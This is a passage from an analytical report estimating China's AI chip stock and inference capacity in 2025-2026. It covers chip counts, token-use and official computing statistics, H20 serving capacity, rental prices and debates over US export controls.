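| Legal | 496,000 | 22% → 17% | 7.4 | 49% → 40% |
| Domestic | 1.78 million | 45% → 61% | 8.8 | 34% → 47% |
| Smuggled | 663,000 | 33% → 23% | 2.4 | 17% → 13% |

Domestic chips would also overtake the legal stock by bandwidth. All 1.5 million chips in Huawei's 2026 output would be equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. Epoch AI's own bandwidth figure is lower, at 300,000 H100s, because it covers only the 240,000 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

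The table leaves out the smaller Chinese makers' 2026 output. If the four largest of them sold as many chips in the second half of the year as IDC counted in the first, the legal share would fall by about one more percentage point measured by arithmetic and three measured by bandwidth. Smuggling at the 2025 rate would have a similar effect. On the other hand, many of Huawei's newest chips were probably not yet in service at the end of the year, while nearly all the H20s had been in China for at least a year and a half.

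The H200s in Hong Kong could change the comparison more than any of these. If all 600,000 went into service, the legal share would rise to 31% by arithmetic and 48% by bandwidth, and legal chips would again have more bandwidth than Chinese ones.

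## Checks from token use and official statistics

Analysts can also estimate China's chip stock from the computing power Chinese AI services need or from government statistics. Reported use passed 500 trillion tokens a day by mid-2026, but that is consistent with anywhere from tens of thousands of chips to millions, too wide a range to determine the size of the stock. The government's figure for computing power is more useful. It was equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s at the end of 2025, fairly close to the 1.8 to 2.0 million H100 equivalents that chip counts give for the mainland.

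### An estimate that starts from demand

In April 2026, ChinaTalk published a detailed estimate of demand by Nick Corvino, a day after a colleague's count of China's chips. Corvino listed the uses of AI he could think of, including chatbots, video generation and surveillance, and estimated how many H100s each would need running continuously. His total for inference is 237,000 H100e.

The largest item, at 50,000 H100e, is use by companies that build AI models into their own software. Corvino started from an OpenAI report that about 200 organisations each used more than 1 trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. Those minimums add up to 290 trillion tokens a year. At his rate of 0.8 million tokens per H100e per hour, processing them would take 41,000 H100s running continuously. He then added rough allowances for other American providers and put Chinese companies at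 40% of the American total.

That 40% looks reasonable for the end of 2025, when ByteDance's cloud service alone had 100 customers using more than 1 trillion tokens a year. 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026) reports that it had over 200 such customers by June 2026. Other items are closer to guesses, and Corvino says he is least confident in the 45,000 H100e he assigned to surveillance, military and industrial systems.

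He turned this demand into a number of chips in four steps:

- He assumes that inference chips are busy 55% of the time, so 237,000 H100e of work needs 431,000 H100e of chips.
- Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. This builds on the 2.788 million hours DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, which Corvino raised by half because he suspects Chinese labs of underreporting. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, each chip provides 2,336 hours, and the work needs 128,000 H100e.
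- Together, inference and training need about 558,000 H100e, which Corvino treats as the minimum.
- He assumes that only 20% of all China's chips are in use, because others are in reserve, in transit, between training runs or not yet online. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million.

### How much the match proves

Corvino's result is almost identical to his colleague's count of chips, which he gives as about 2.7 million H100e including rented ones. The separate stocks in that count add up to slightly more, about 2.8 million. The two writers didn't share their numbers until both had finished, so neither could adjust his answer to fit. But the match depends on the 20%, which Corvino took from conversations and from the range commonly proposed. He considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible; 10% gives 5.6 million and 30% gives 1.9 million. He thinks inference utilisation could also be anywhere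 from 40% to 70%, and varying both widens the range to between 1.6 and 7.2 million.

The chip count also has a range, from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Two ranges this wide would probably overlap even if one method were badly wrong, so the close agreement of their middle values is mostly luck. Corvino acknowledges that both estimates may be wrong in ways that cancel out.

His calculation also seems to count idle time twice. He defines whole-fleet utilisation as the share of all purchased chips in use at a given moment. By that definition, he should have divided the number of chips in use by 20%. That number is about 271,000 H100e, with 237,000 for inference and an average of 34,000 for training. He instead divided 558,000, which already includes idle chips.

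| Whole-fleet utilisation | Corvino's method | Counting idle time once |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million | 2.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |

If idle time is counted only once, his middle estimate is about half his colleague's chip count. It is closer to the 1.8 million H100e inside China, which is arguably the better comparison because Chinese companies only rent the other million or so.

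### A thirtyfold gap

Official figures for token use are far higher than Corvino's estimate allows. If each H100e serves 0.8 million tokens an hour, 237,000 H100e would serve about 4.6 trillion tokens a day. But Zhu reported in *China's Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months* that Liu Liehong, head of China's National Data Administration, said in March 2026 that the country was using more than 140 trillion a day. At that rate, China would use as many tokens in about two days as Corvino counted for OpenAI's large customers in a year (290 trillion).

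A ChinaTalk reader calculated that processing 140 trillion tokens a day at Corvino's rate would take 7.3 million H100e. That is about four times as many as China had.

The most likely problem is the rate, which works out at 222 tokens a second. That is roughly an H100's theoretical peak when serving only four or five users of a 70-billion-parameter model at once, and large operators serve many more users per chip. Corvino also applies the rate inconsistently. He estimates that 300 million casual users, at 1,000 tokens a day each, need only about 1,000 H100e, which implies 12.5 million tokens per H100e per hour, or 16 times his rate for companies.

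### A rate from DeepSeek's own servers

DeepSeek disclosed that its V3 and R1 models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens over 24 hours on 27 and 28 February 2025. The models ran on an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800s each, or 1,814 chips. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reprints the main figures.

Of the input tokens, 342 billion, or 56.3%, were cached, so DeepSeek could reuse stored results for them at almost no computing cost.

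DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other, though the company had a reason to present its system as efficient, because it published them alongside a theoretical profit margin of 545%, as 智东西 (2025) reported. DeepSeek also gave speeds of 73,700 input tokens a second for a server processing prompts and 14,800 output tokens a second for a server generating answers, according to SourcePulse's *open-infra-index by deepseek-ai*. At those speeds, the day's input would occupy 95 servers and its output 131, a total of 226 to 227, as DeepSeek reported.

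LMSYS, an independent team, reports an even higher speed on similar hardware, at 22,300 output tokens a second per server of eight H100s with prompts of 2,000 tokens. DeepSeek's real service ran at about two thirds of that speed. This is a little above the 55% Corvino assumes for inference, although longer conversations or different software could also explain why the service was slower than the test.

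An H800 counts as one H100e, so DeepSeek's figures can replace Corvino's rate without conversion. The number of chips needed then depends on what the official total includes.

| If the 140 trillion tokens are | Tokens per H800 per day | H800s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output in DeepSeek's proportions, including cached input | 428 million | 330,000 |
| The same, but without cached input | 239 million | 590,000 |
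| Output only | 93 million | 1.5 million |
| Corvino's rate, for comparison | 19 million | 7.3 million |

These are daily averages, but an operator needs enough chips for its busiest hours. DeepSeek's use peaked at 278 servers, 23% above the average, and DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) explains that the company switched spare servers to research and training at night. Allowing for the peak raises the first two results to about 400,000 and 720,000 chips. Each is below the 1.8 to 2.0 million H100e in China at the end of 2025.

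Before that allowance, the first two results are 16% to 32% of the chips in the country. Corvino's 20% falls in that range, but this doesn't confirm it, because most of China's chips aren't H800s and most of its tokens don't come from DeepSeek's models.

### Why token totals are hard to compare

DeepSeek's figures come from early 2025, when most people used AI to chat. Agents, which carry out long tasks by calling a model repeatedly, use a very different mix of tokens. They send the whole task history with each call, and the model has already processed nearly all of it.

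SemiAnalysis recorded real programming agents for the AgentX benchmark. According to vLLM (2026), the median call in those records had 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, and more than 96% of the input was cached. A typical call would therefore add over 142,000 tokens to a total that includes cached input, although the chips fully process only about 6,100 of them.

If all 140 trillion tokens were of this kind, DeepSeek's speeds would imply that about 19,000 H800s could serve them. That is certainly too low, because the chips still have to read the long cache for every new token, and the average cache in DeepSeek's service was only 4,989 tokens long. Even so, the calculation shows that a token total is a poor guide to the number of chips needed unless the share of cached input is known. National totals could double because agents reread the same context more often, with only a small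 increase in computing work.

ByteDance's prices also reflect the differences between kinds of token. 证券时报 reports that ByteDance charges 6 yuan per million input tokens for its Doubao 2.1 Pro model, 30 yuan per million output tokens and 1.2 yuan per million cached input tokens. Prices depend on more than cost, but output tokens probably take more computing than cached input tokens, since ByteDance charges 25 times as much for them.

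The number of chips needed also depends on model size. Processing 140 trillion tokens a day, with DeepSeek's mix of tokens, would take about 760,000 H20s at the speeds Ant Group measured for R1. The much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take about 1.1 million of the 141-gigabyte H20s, based on LMSYS' best speeds of 8,450 input and 4,670 output tokens a second per server. Both estimates assume the chips run at full load all day. A small model that drafts replies or sorts messages might need a tenth as many chips. Officials don't break the national total down by model.

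Some of the tokens represent video rather than text. A 90-second episode of an AI-made drama takes 5 to 10 million tokens, compared with about 1,000 for an everyday question, according to the news site 观察者网's *激增1400倍的Token背后，中国大模型正在悄悄改变什么？* (2026). The computation needed for a video token can be quite different from that needed for a text token.

On 5 December 2026, Xinhua's *생산·유통·응용까지...작은 토큰으로 여는 거대한 AI 생태계* (2026) reported that China was still completing its standards for metering and billing tokens.

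### The latest totals

The newest national figure, more than 500 trillion tokens a day, isn't part of the series that reached 140 trillion in March. 观察者网 reports two figures for June 2026: 175 trillion from official monitoring, and 500 trillion from an estimate that covers more of the industry.

| Date | Tokens per day | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 100 billion | China, official |
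| Early 2025 | Over 1 trillion | China, official |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion | China, official |
| March 2026 | Over 140 trillion | China, official |
| March 2026 | Over 100 trillion | ByteDance |
| June 2026 | 175 trillion | China, official monitoring |
| June 2026 | 500 trillion | China, wider estimate |
| June 2026 | Over 180 trillion | ByteDance's Doubao models |
| October 2026 | About 4 trillion | China Telecom |

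The wider estimate is now the one usually cited. TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) says this estimate measures total processing by models, not the number of users. A Tencent executive also gave a figure of 500 trillion tokens a day for July, according to EconoTimes' *Tencent Executive Links China's 500 Trillion Daily Token Calls to AI Growth* (2026). 李's *从1000亿到500万亿* (2026) reports that speakers at a Beijing computing conference in mid-November were still citing June's 500 trillion and comparing it with the 100 billion of early 2024. Their comparison implies 5,000-fold growth but probably mixes two definitions; the officially monitored figure grew 1,750-fold.

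ByteDance's numbers are hard to reconcile with the monitored series. CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026) puts the company above 100 trillion tokens a day in March, or more than 70% of the national total. In June its Doubao models alone passed 180 trillion, more than the official monitored total for the whole country, so the monitored figure must leave out some of ByteDance's tokens. The missing tokens might come from its own apps, users abroad or cached input, but neither side has published a definition that would show which.

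CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026) reports an official total of 21.1 quadrillion tokens for 2025. That is about 11 times the 1.944 quadrillion that 证券时报 cites for public clouds alone, half of which were at ByteDance's cloud service. Most of the difference may be use inside companies' own apps. *2026年中国词元经济产业链全景分析报告* (2026), by the market research firm iiMedia Research, gives a total of 24.6 quadrillion.

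Even the official figures for 2025 are not quite consistent. The annual total of 21.1 quadrillion tokens works out to an average of 58 trillion a day. If daily use had grown at a steady percentage rate from 1 trillion to 100 trillion tokens over the year, the total would have been only about 7.8 quadrillion. Either most of the growth came early in the year or officials counted the annual total more broadly than the daily figures.

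Adding up companies' figures could count some tokens twice, because a cloud company may run another company's model and both may report the same tokens. China Telecom's figure may overlap with those of model makers in this way. It reported over 120 trillion tokens for October 2026, according to 杨 (2026), in *中国电信董事长柯瑞文：10月Token调用规模超120万亿*. The overlap would hardly matter here, because ByteDance handled more than 120 trillion tokens every day.

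At DeepSeek's 2025 rates, 500 trillion tokens a day would need about 1.2 million H800s if the total includes cached input and 2.1 million if it doesn't. The higher number is more than all the chips in China at the end of 2025. The chip counts aren't necessarily too low, because software has improved since early 2025, agents have probably raised the share of cached input, and some of the tokens may run on chips rented abroad.

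Corvino's scenarios for 2026 hold the rate fixed. He calculated that fivefold growth in inference would then require about 11 million H100e, far more than any estimate of Chinese chip supply. Reported use did grow fivefold in the first half of the year, from 100 trillion to 500 trillion tokens a day, although part of that growth came from the wider definition.

### The government's count of computing power

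Official statistics on computing power avoid most of these problems because they measure machines. The National Data Administration put China's "intelligent computing" at 1.59 million petaflops (1,590 exaflops) at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). A petaflop is a quadrillion operations a second.

The number of chips needed to supply 1.59 million petaflops depends on the number format, since the same chip is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. CGTN (2026) labels the next figure in the series, 1.88 million petaflops at the end of March 2026, as 16-bit. If the earlier figure is also 16-bit, it is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s, each of which performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about one petaflop.

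That assumes officials didn't use the doubled speeds some makers quote for sparse arithmetic. If they did, the total would be only 800,000 H100s, less than ChinaTalk's count of Chinese-made chips alone, so officials more likely used the ordinary speeds.

"Intelligent computing" means machines suited to AI. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, which China's industry ministry (MIIT) and other agencies issued in 2023, treats it separately from supercomputing. Published summaries don't list the chips included in the total. It may include cheaper cards that the chip counts leave out, and it presumably excludes chips rented abroad.

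The official figure of 1.6 million is above the roughly 1.35 million H100e estimated for legal and Chinese-made chips, but below the total of 1.8 or 2.0 million that includes smuggled chips. This may be because data centres report their computing power regardless of where the chips came from, and some chips were not yet installed. But there could also be fewer smuggled chips than analysts think, or cheap cards could account for part of the difference.

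Corvino's 20% would leave four fifths of the fleet idle. If 1.6 million H100e were installed, chips in transit or in storage can't explain that, so most of the idle chips would have to be in data centres. Alibaba did measure use of 13% to 34% on some of its H20s, but those chips served models that customers rarely used.

Older official figures look inconsistent with this series, probably because they use a different number format. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) reports that the industry ministry counted 90 exaflops of intelligent computing at the end of 2024, while *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025) puts the ministry's count at 788 exaflops six months later. That increase would have required about 700,000 H100s in half a year, well above any estimate of what China acquired. The lower figure probably refers to 32-bit arithmetic, in which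 an H100 is about 15 times slower.

The total had risen to 2.4 million petaflops by July 2026, National Business Daily reported from a National Data Administration briefing. The increase since December is equivalent to about 820,000 H100s, roughly twice the computing power of the chips that Huawei and its four largest Chinese rivals shipped in the first half of the year. Some of the difference may be chips that data centres bought in 2025 but installed in 2026. Smuggled chips and Nvidia's weaker cards could account for some of the rest.

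Officials can monitor only part of this capacity directly. In March, data centres with 1.37 million petaflops, or 73% of the total, were connected to a national computing platform. By July, connected capacity had grown to only 1.4 million petaflops, or 58% of the total, so most of the reported growth was in machines outside the platform.

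## What the stock allows China to deploy

In theory, China's 1.5 million H20s could hold about 93,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model and write chatbot answers for 7 to 11 million people at once. They could run only about 280,000 to 2.7 million agents at once, because agents' requests are much longer. The exact number depends on how much earlier work the chips can reuse. No single company has all of these chips, and rents in 2026 suggest that China was short of strong chips while weaker ones were cheap.

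### A trillion-parameter model on H20s

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce running Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. K2.6 has 1 trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them for each token. In May 2026 it was the most capable open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on Epoch's index, though Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.

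At 8 bits, the parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes. An H20 has 96 gigabytes, so one copy needs at least 11 chips. Operators usually work with whole servers of eight, which makes 16 chips the practical minimum. Sixteen H20s have 1,536 gigabytes, leaving 536 for the key-value caches of users' conversations. At 16 chips per copy, 1,495,000 H20s could hold about 93,000 copies.

Storing the parameters in 4 bits, as Epoch assumes, would halve the model's size, so a copy would fit on one server and the stock could hold twice as many copies. The stock couldn't serve twice as many users, because each copy would have half as many chips and the H20 would still have to calculate in 8 bits.

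The number of users also depends on how fast they expect answers. Epoch AI assumes at least 35 tokens a second for each user, which is much faster than people read. It compared its model with 111 test runs of the similar Kimi K2.5 and found that Nvidia chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth. Applied to H20s, the calculation goes like this:

- At 65% of peak, 16 H20s perform about 3,080 trillion operations a second.
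- A request with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output takes about 730 trillion operations, four fifths of them to process the prompt.
- The chips can therefore complete 4.2 requests a second, or about 4,200 output tokens. At 35 tokens a second each, that is enough for 120 users.
- With 93,000 copies, the whole stock could serve about 11 million users at once.

This speed is possible only if the chips use speculative decoding to draft tokens ahead. At 30% of peak bandwidth, 16 H20s need 52 milliseconds to read all the parameters, so without drafting each user would get fewer than 20 tokens a second. Epoch estimates that the best drafting methods triple decode speed. The calculation leaves out the extra arithmetic needed to check the drafts.

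Ant Group's tests suggest a somewhat lower number. Its fastest service level also gave each user about 35 tokens a second, with 12 users on each chip that generated answers. At the speeds Ant measured for DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model that nevertheless uses slightly more parameters per token, 16 H20s would serve about 73 users with requests of this length, and the whole stock would serve 7 million.

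Even the lower figure, seven million users receiving 35 tokens a second, amounts to about 21 trillion output tokens a day, or 15 answers of 1,000 tokens for every person in China. Reaching that total would require every H20 to run at full load day and night and do no other work.

### Agents and long contexts

The next table applies the same calculation to longer requests. The first three rows use Epoch's request sizes. The last row assumes the chips can reuse stored results for 96% of the input, about the share SemiAnalysis recorded for real programming agents.

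| Input and output tokens | Cache per request (GB) | Requests that fit in memory, per copy | Requests served at 35 tokens a second, per copy | All H20s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 0.3 | 1,700 | 120 | 11 million |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 0.9 | 590 | 33 | 3.1 million |
| 128,000 and 1,000, no reuse | 4.5 | 118 | 3 | 280,000 |
| 128,000 and 1,000, 96% reused | 4.5 | 118 | 28 | 2.7 million |

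Going from 8,000 to 128,000 input tokens multiplies the input by 16 but the computation by about 41, because the attention step relates each token to all the earlier ones. The number of users the chips can serve falls by the same factor of about 41. Reusing stored results raises that number about tenfold, but the chips still have to run attention over the whole record for every new token, so an agent still takes more than four times as much computing capacity to serve as a chatbot user.

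Reuse also takes memory, because an agent often pauses while a program runs or a web page loads, and the operator has to keep its 4.5-gigabyte cache in the meantime. Each copy has room for 118 such caches, so about 90 agents could wait while 28 write. With more agents than that, the operator would have to move caches to slower memory or process the whole record again.

The stock could therefore give everyone in China a chatbot, but only a small part of the workforce an agent. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that there are about 30 million software engineers worldwide. It also estimates that the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second running Kimi K2.6, depending on request length. China's H20s could generate about 2% as many at each of Epoch's three request sizes.

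### Who has the H20s

No public record shows how the H20s are divided among Chinese companies, but ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent placed most of the known orders. If these three hold 80% of the stock in equal shares, each has about 400,000 chips, enough to run 25,000 copies of Kimi K2.6 serving 700,000 agents. A start-up that rented 10,000 H20s could run 625 copies serving about 18,000 agents.

Smaller companies seem to get much less than they want. According to Gasgoo's *Not Hype, the Compute Shortage Is Real* (2026), the brokerage Dongwu Securities found that only the top cloud providers could get reasonably sufficient high-end computing power, while demand from smaller providers and model developers was far from met. This matters because some of the best-known Chinese models come from companies without a large cloud business, such as Moonshot and Z.ai.

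The large companies can't use all their H20s for chatbots and agents either. ByteDance's video feeds and Tencent's advertising depend on recommendation models, which also run on AI chips. The companies' researchers need chips for inference too, as IFP pointed out in 2025. They use it to produce synthetic data (training material that one model writes for another) and for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and is rewarded for the successful attempts. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating those attempts, which H20s do well. If a company used half its H20s for such work, it could serve only half as many users.

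Some H20s may also be in places where they are hard to use. In *Ban the H20*, a 2025 guest article for ChinaTalk, Somala cites an Alibaba Cloud researcher who said that many supposed clusters of 10,000 chips were really unconnected chips in different locations. This is a serious problem for training, but inference on a model like Kimi K2.6 needs only 16 connected H20s. Somala argues that inference could therefore put much of China's idle hardware to use.

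### Scarcity and slack in 2026

Server rents show which chips Chinese companies were short of. The price-reporting company Shanghai Metals Market (SMM) collects rental quotes for eight-chip servers. SMM's *H200 price rises to 140,000 yuan/month* (2026) gives the quotes for the H200 and H100, and its *Huawei 910B2 Exit Dilemma* (2026) gives those for Huawei chips.

| Chip | Date in 2026 | Monthly rent for eight chips (yuan) | Yuan per chip per hour | Yuan per H100e per hour |
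|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | August | 140,000 | 24 | 24 |
| Nvidia H100 | August | 76,000 | 13 | 13 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | July | 13,500–15,000 | 2.3–2.6 | 6–9 |

An H200 cost roughly ten times as much to rent as a 910B, although it has only about three times the arithmetic speed and bandwidth. Customers were evidently willing to pay extra for large memory, fast links and Nvidia's software. If computing power were interchangeable, they would have rented the cheaper chips until the prices evened out. The H200 also cost 1.8 times as much as an H100 with the same arithmetic speed, which fits the earlier test in which an H200 served about as many users as two H100s. These are asking prices from a few providers, and the H100 figure is a single offer.

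There is less evidence about the H20 itself. SMM's new rental index, which combines H20s with other chips, stood at 16.5 yuan (about $2.50) per H100-equivalent hour on 20 November, according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026). But SMM (2026) didn't state how many H20s equal one H100 when it announced the index, so the index can't show whether H20s specifically became more expensive.

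Rising rents don't prove a specifically Chinese shortage. Gasgoo also cites SemiAnalysis data showing that H100 rents outside China rose 40% in the five months to April 2026. Nvidia said in November that B300 rents had risen more than 60% since the chip's launch (张, 2026, *英伟达GPU租赁价格上涨，摩尔、寒武纪、壁仞等国产算力股走强*).

People in the industry describe both shortage and waste. At a conference in Shanghai in November, Xie Rendong of Tencent Financial Cloud said that demand for computing was growing three times as fast as supply. Zheng Zheng, who works for a Shanghai network company, said surplus and shortage existed at the same time, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). He said this was because customers need particular types of chip, data centres are full at peak hours but idle at others, and the places with cheap electricity have few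 customers. Both work for companies that sell computing services, but the wide gap in rents supports Zheng's point about chip types.

Chinese factories couldn't meet demand for AI chips in 2026. China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) put the year's domestic supply at 3.5 million chips, including about a million made abroad, against demand for more than 5 million. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw Beijing's July plan to admit some H200s as a way to ease a shortage of chips for training.

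The shortage got worse in November, when the United States restricted the rental of Nvidia chips abroad. Tencent considered moving up to half its 2027 Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, but they couldn't keep up with demand (AsiaOne, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, 2026). Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the US rule "sets everyone back in China". Nvidia was also tightening its own policy. Downing reported that Nvidia's cloud partners faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers, and that the black-market price of a B300 rack had reached $2.8 million (*Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, 2026).

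The popularity of Chinese models abroad is not evidence that China has spare chips, because anyone can run an open-weight model on their own hardware. A Chinese official quoted by Yicai Global said that Chinese models processed 119 trillion tokens on the American marketplace OpenRouter in one week of November, more than American models did. Part of that use probably ran on chips that no Chinese company owns or rents.

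### Do inference chips help to develop models?

The dispute in Washington over the H20 was largely about whether a chip for running models also helps build them. IFP argued in April 2025 that it does, because synthetic data and reinforcement learning had made inference part of model development. It also argued that Chinese buyers could not get an equally good alternative in large numbers. Somala added that AI systems may increasingly do AI research themselves, so a country with more inference capacity could run more experiments.

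His article makes a weaker argument about efficiency. It says that OpenAI's o1 cost about 27 times as much to run as DeepSeek's R1, and that a 30-fold efficiency advantage would let China do twice as much inference as the United States with a fifteenth of the hardware. But 27 is also the ratio of the two companies' prices ($60 and $2.19 per million output tokens), which include profit margins. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies could adopt them.

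In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* (2025), the policy writer Anton Leicht makes the best case for selling the H20, without fully endorsing it. He calls it a chip "for deployment, not development". He accepts that it can improve existing models, but says a country with only H20s couldn't build a competitive frontier model. On this view, US controls had so far targeted frontier development and left the wider Chinese economy alone. A ban on inference chips would abandon that limit and might provoke Beijing into a more dangerous response. Continued sales would also keep Chinese companies on Nvidia's software for longer, delaying a Chinese alternative.

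The chip counts partly support his technical claim. DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.788 million H800-hours. Based on arithmetic speed, that equals about 18.6 million H20-hours, so 10,000 H20s could do the same work in 78 days if they ran as efficiently. A developer could therefore have used H20s to train a model that was competitive at the end of 2024, and IFP thought Tencent had probably trained its Hunyuan-Large model on them. But the H20 is a poor chip for much larger training runs. For illustration, a model that took 100 times as much computing as V3 would occupy all of China's H20s for 52 days, or one company's 400,000 for more than six months.

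Leicht himself raises a stronger objection, which is that every H20 that serves users frees a better chip for training. In large services, the H20 stock can replace about 500,000 H100s. Epoch estimates that China's H800s and smuggled chips total about 780,000 H100e. Without the H20s, Chinese companies would have had to use nearly two thirds of those stronger chips to serve the same users, or serve fewer people. The H20 probably contributes to development mostly in this indirect way. Beijing's reported instruction to use H200s for training and Chinese chips for inference follows the same logic.

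### What happened after H20 sales ended

Ending H20 sales in April 2025 slowed the growth of Chinese capacity but didn't stop it. About 920,000 H20s that Chinese companies wanted never arrived. They would have enlarged the stock by about 60%, enough to run another 1.6 million agents. Reported token use kept climbing and passed 140 trillion a day in March 2026, as companies used better software, Chinese chips and rented chips. The H20s already in China kept working, which fits Somala's warning that controls on inference chips take effect slowly because old chips stay useful for years.

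Leicht's argument that sales would keep China dependent on Nvidia became much weaker when Beijing began discouraging H20 purchases. He also thought China was unlikely to export its own AI chips while it had a shortage at home, and worried that H20 sales would ease that shortage. But Huawei built a small cluster for foreign customers in November 2026, during a shortage.

The restrictions on overseas rentals are a better test of what H20s can do for development, because they removed access to stronger chips but left the H20s in place. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Z.ai postponed the release of its GLM-5.5 model from November 2026 to the end of the year or later, and that Moonshot's gap between major models could grow from six months to twelve or more. Nvidia chips abroad had been crucial to developing Moonshot's Kimi K3.

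China's 1.5 million H20s didn't cushion the loss of those chips, which suggests that H20s can't easily replace them and supports Leicht's distinction between deployment and development. But there are two other possible explanations. Start-ups own few H20s, and Cornelißen also blames American companies' new protections against distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers.

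### Whether more chips can replace better ones

Unlike all these writers, Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, argued in an April 2026 podcast interview that China already had enough computing power to build frontier AI. He said that if its chips were weaker, China could link four or ten times as many because it had plenty of energy. He had a commercial interest in this argument, since it implies that export controls achieve little.

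ChinaTalk replied that chips aren't interchangeable. Huang had said that China makes 60% of the world's mainstream chips, but most of those go into products such as cars and washing machines. ChinaTalk also raised the problem of slow links between chips, which affects even Nvidia's B200s. Eight B200s can read their own memories at a combined 64 terabytes a second but can exchange only 14.4 terabytes a second with one another. Thousands of chips training one model must repeatedly combine their results, so slow links can leave them idle much of the time.

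Huang's reasoning about inference is better than this reply suggests, because the 93,000 copies of Kimi K2.6 in the example never need to communicate with one another. Ten times as many H20s could serve ten times as many users if the chips in each group of 16 were well connected. But China can't get that many chips. Huawei's expected 2026 output has less than 4% of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's, and Chinese buyers already want more chips than they can find. Plentiful electricity doesn't fix that shortage. For training, the delays at Z.ai and Moonshot are evidence against his claim that China already has enough.

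The disagreement affects how export limits should work. According to ChinaTalk, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, first proposed limiting China's total AI computing power to 10% of America's. That limit would make sense if chips were interchangeable. His later bill, the SCALE Act, would instead allow exports of chips with up to 110% of the performance of the best chips China can make at scale. Whether the H20 would qualify depends on the measure of performance. It has a fifth of the arithmetic speed of Huawei's 910C but 125% of the memory bandwidth.
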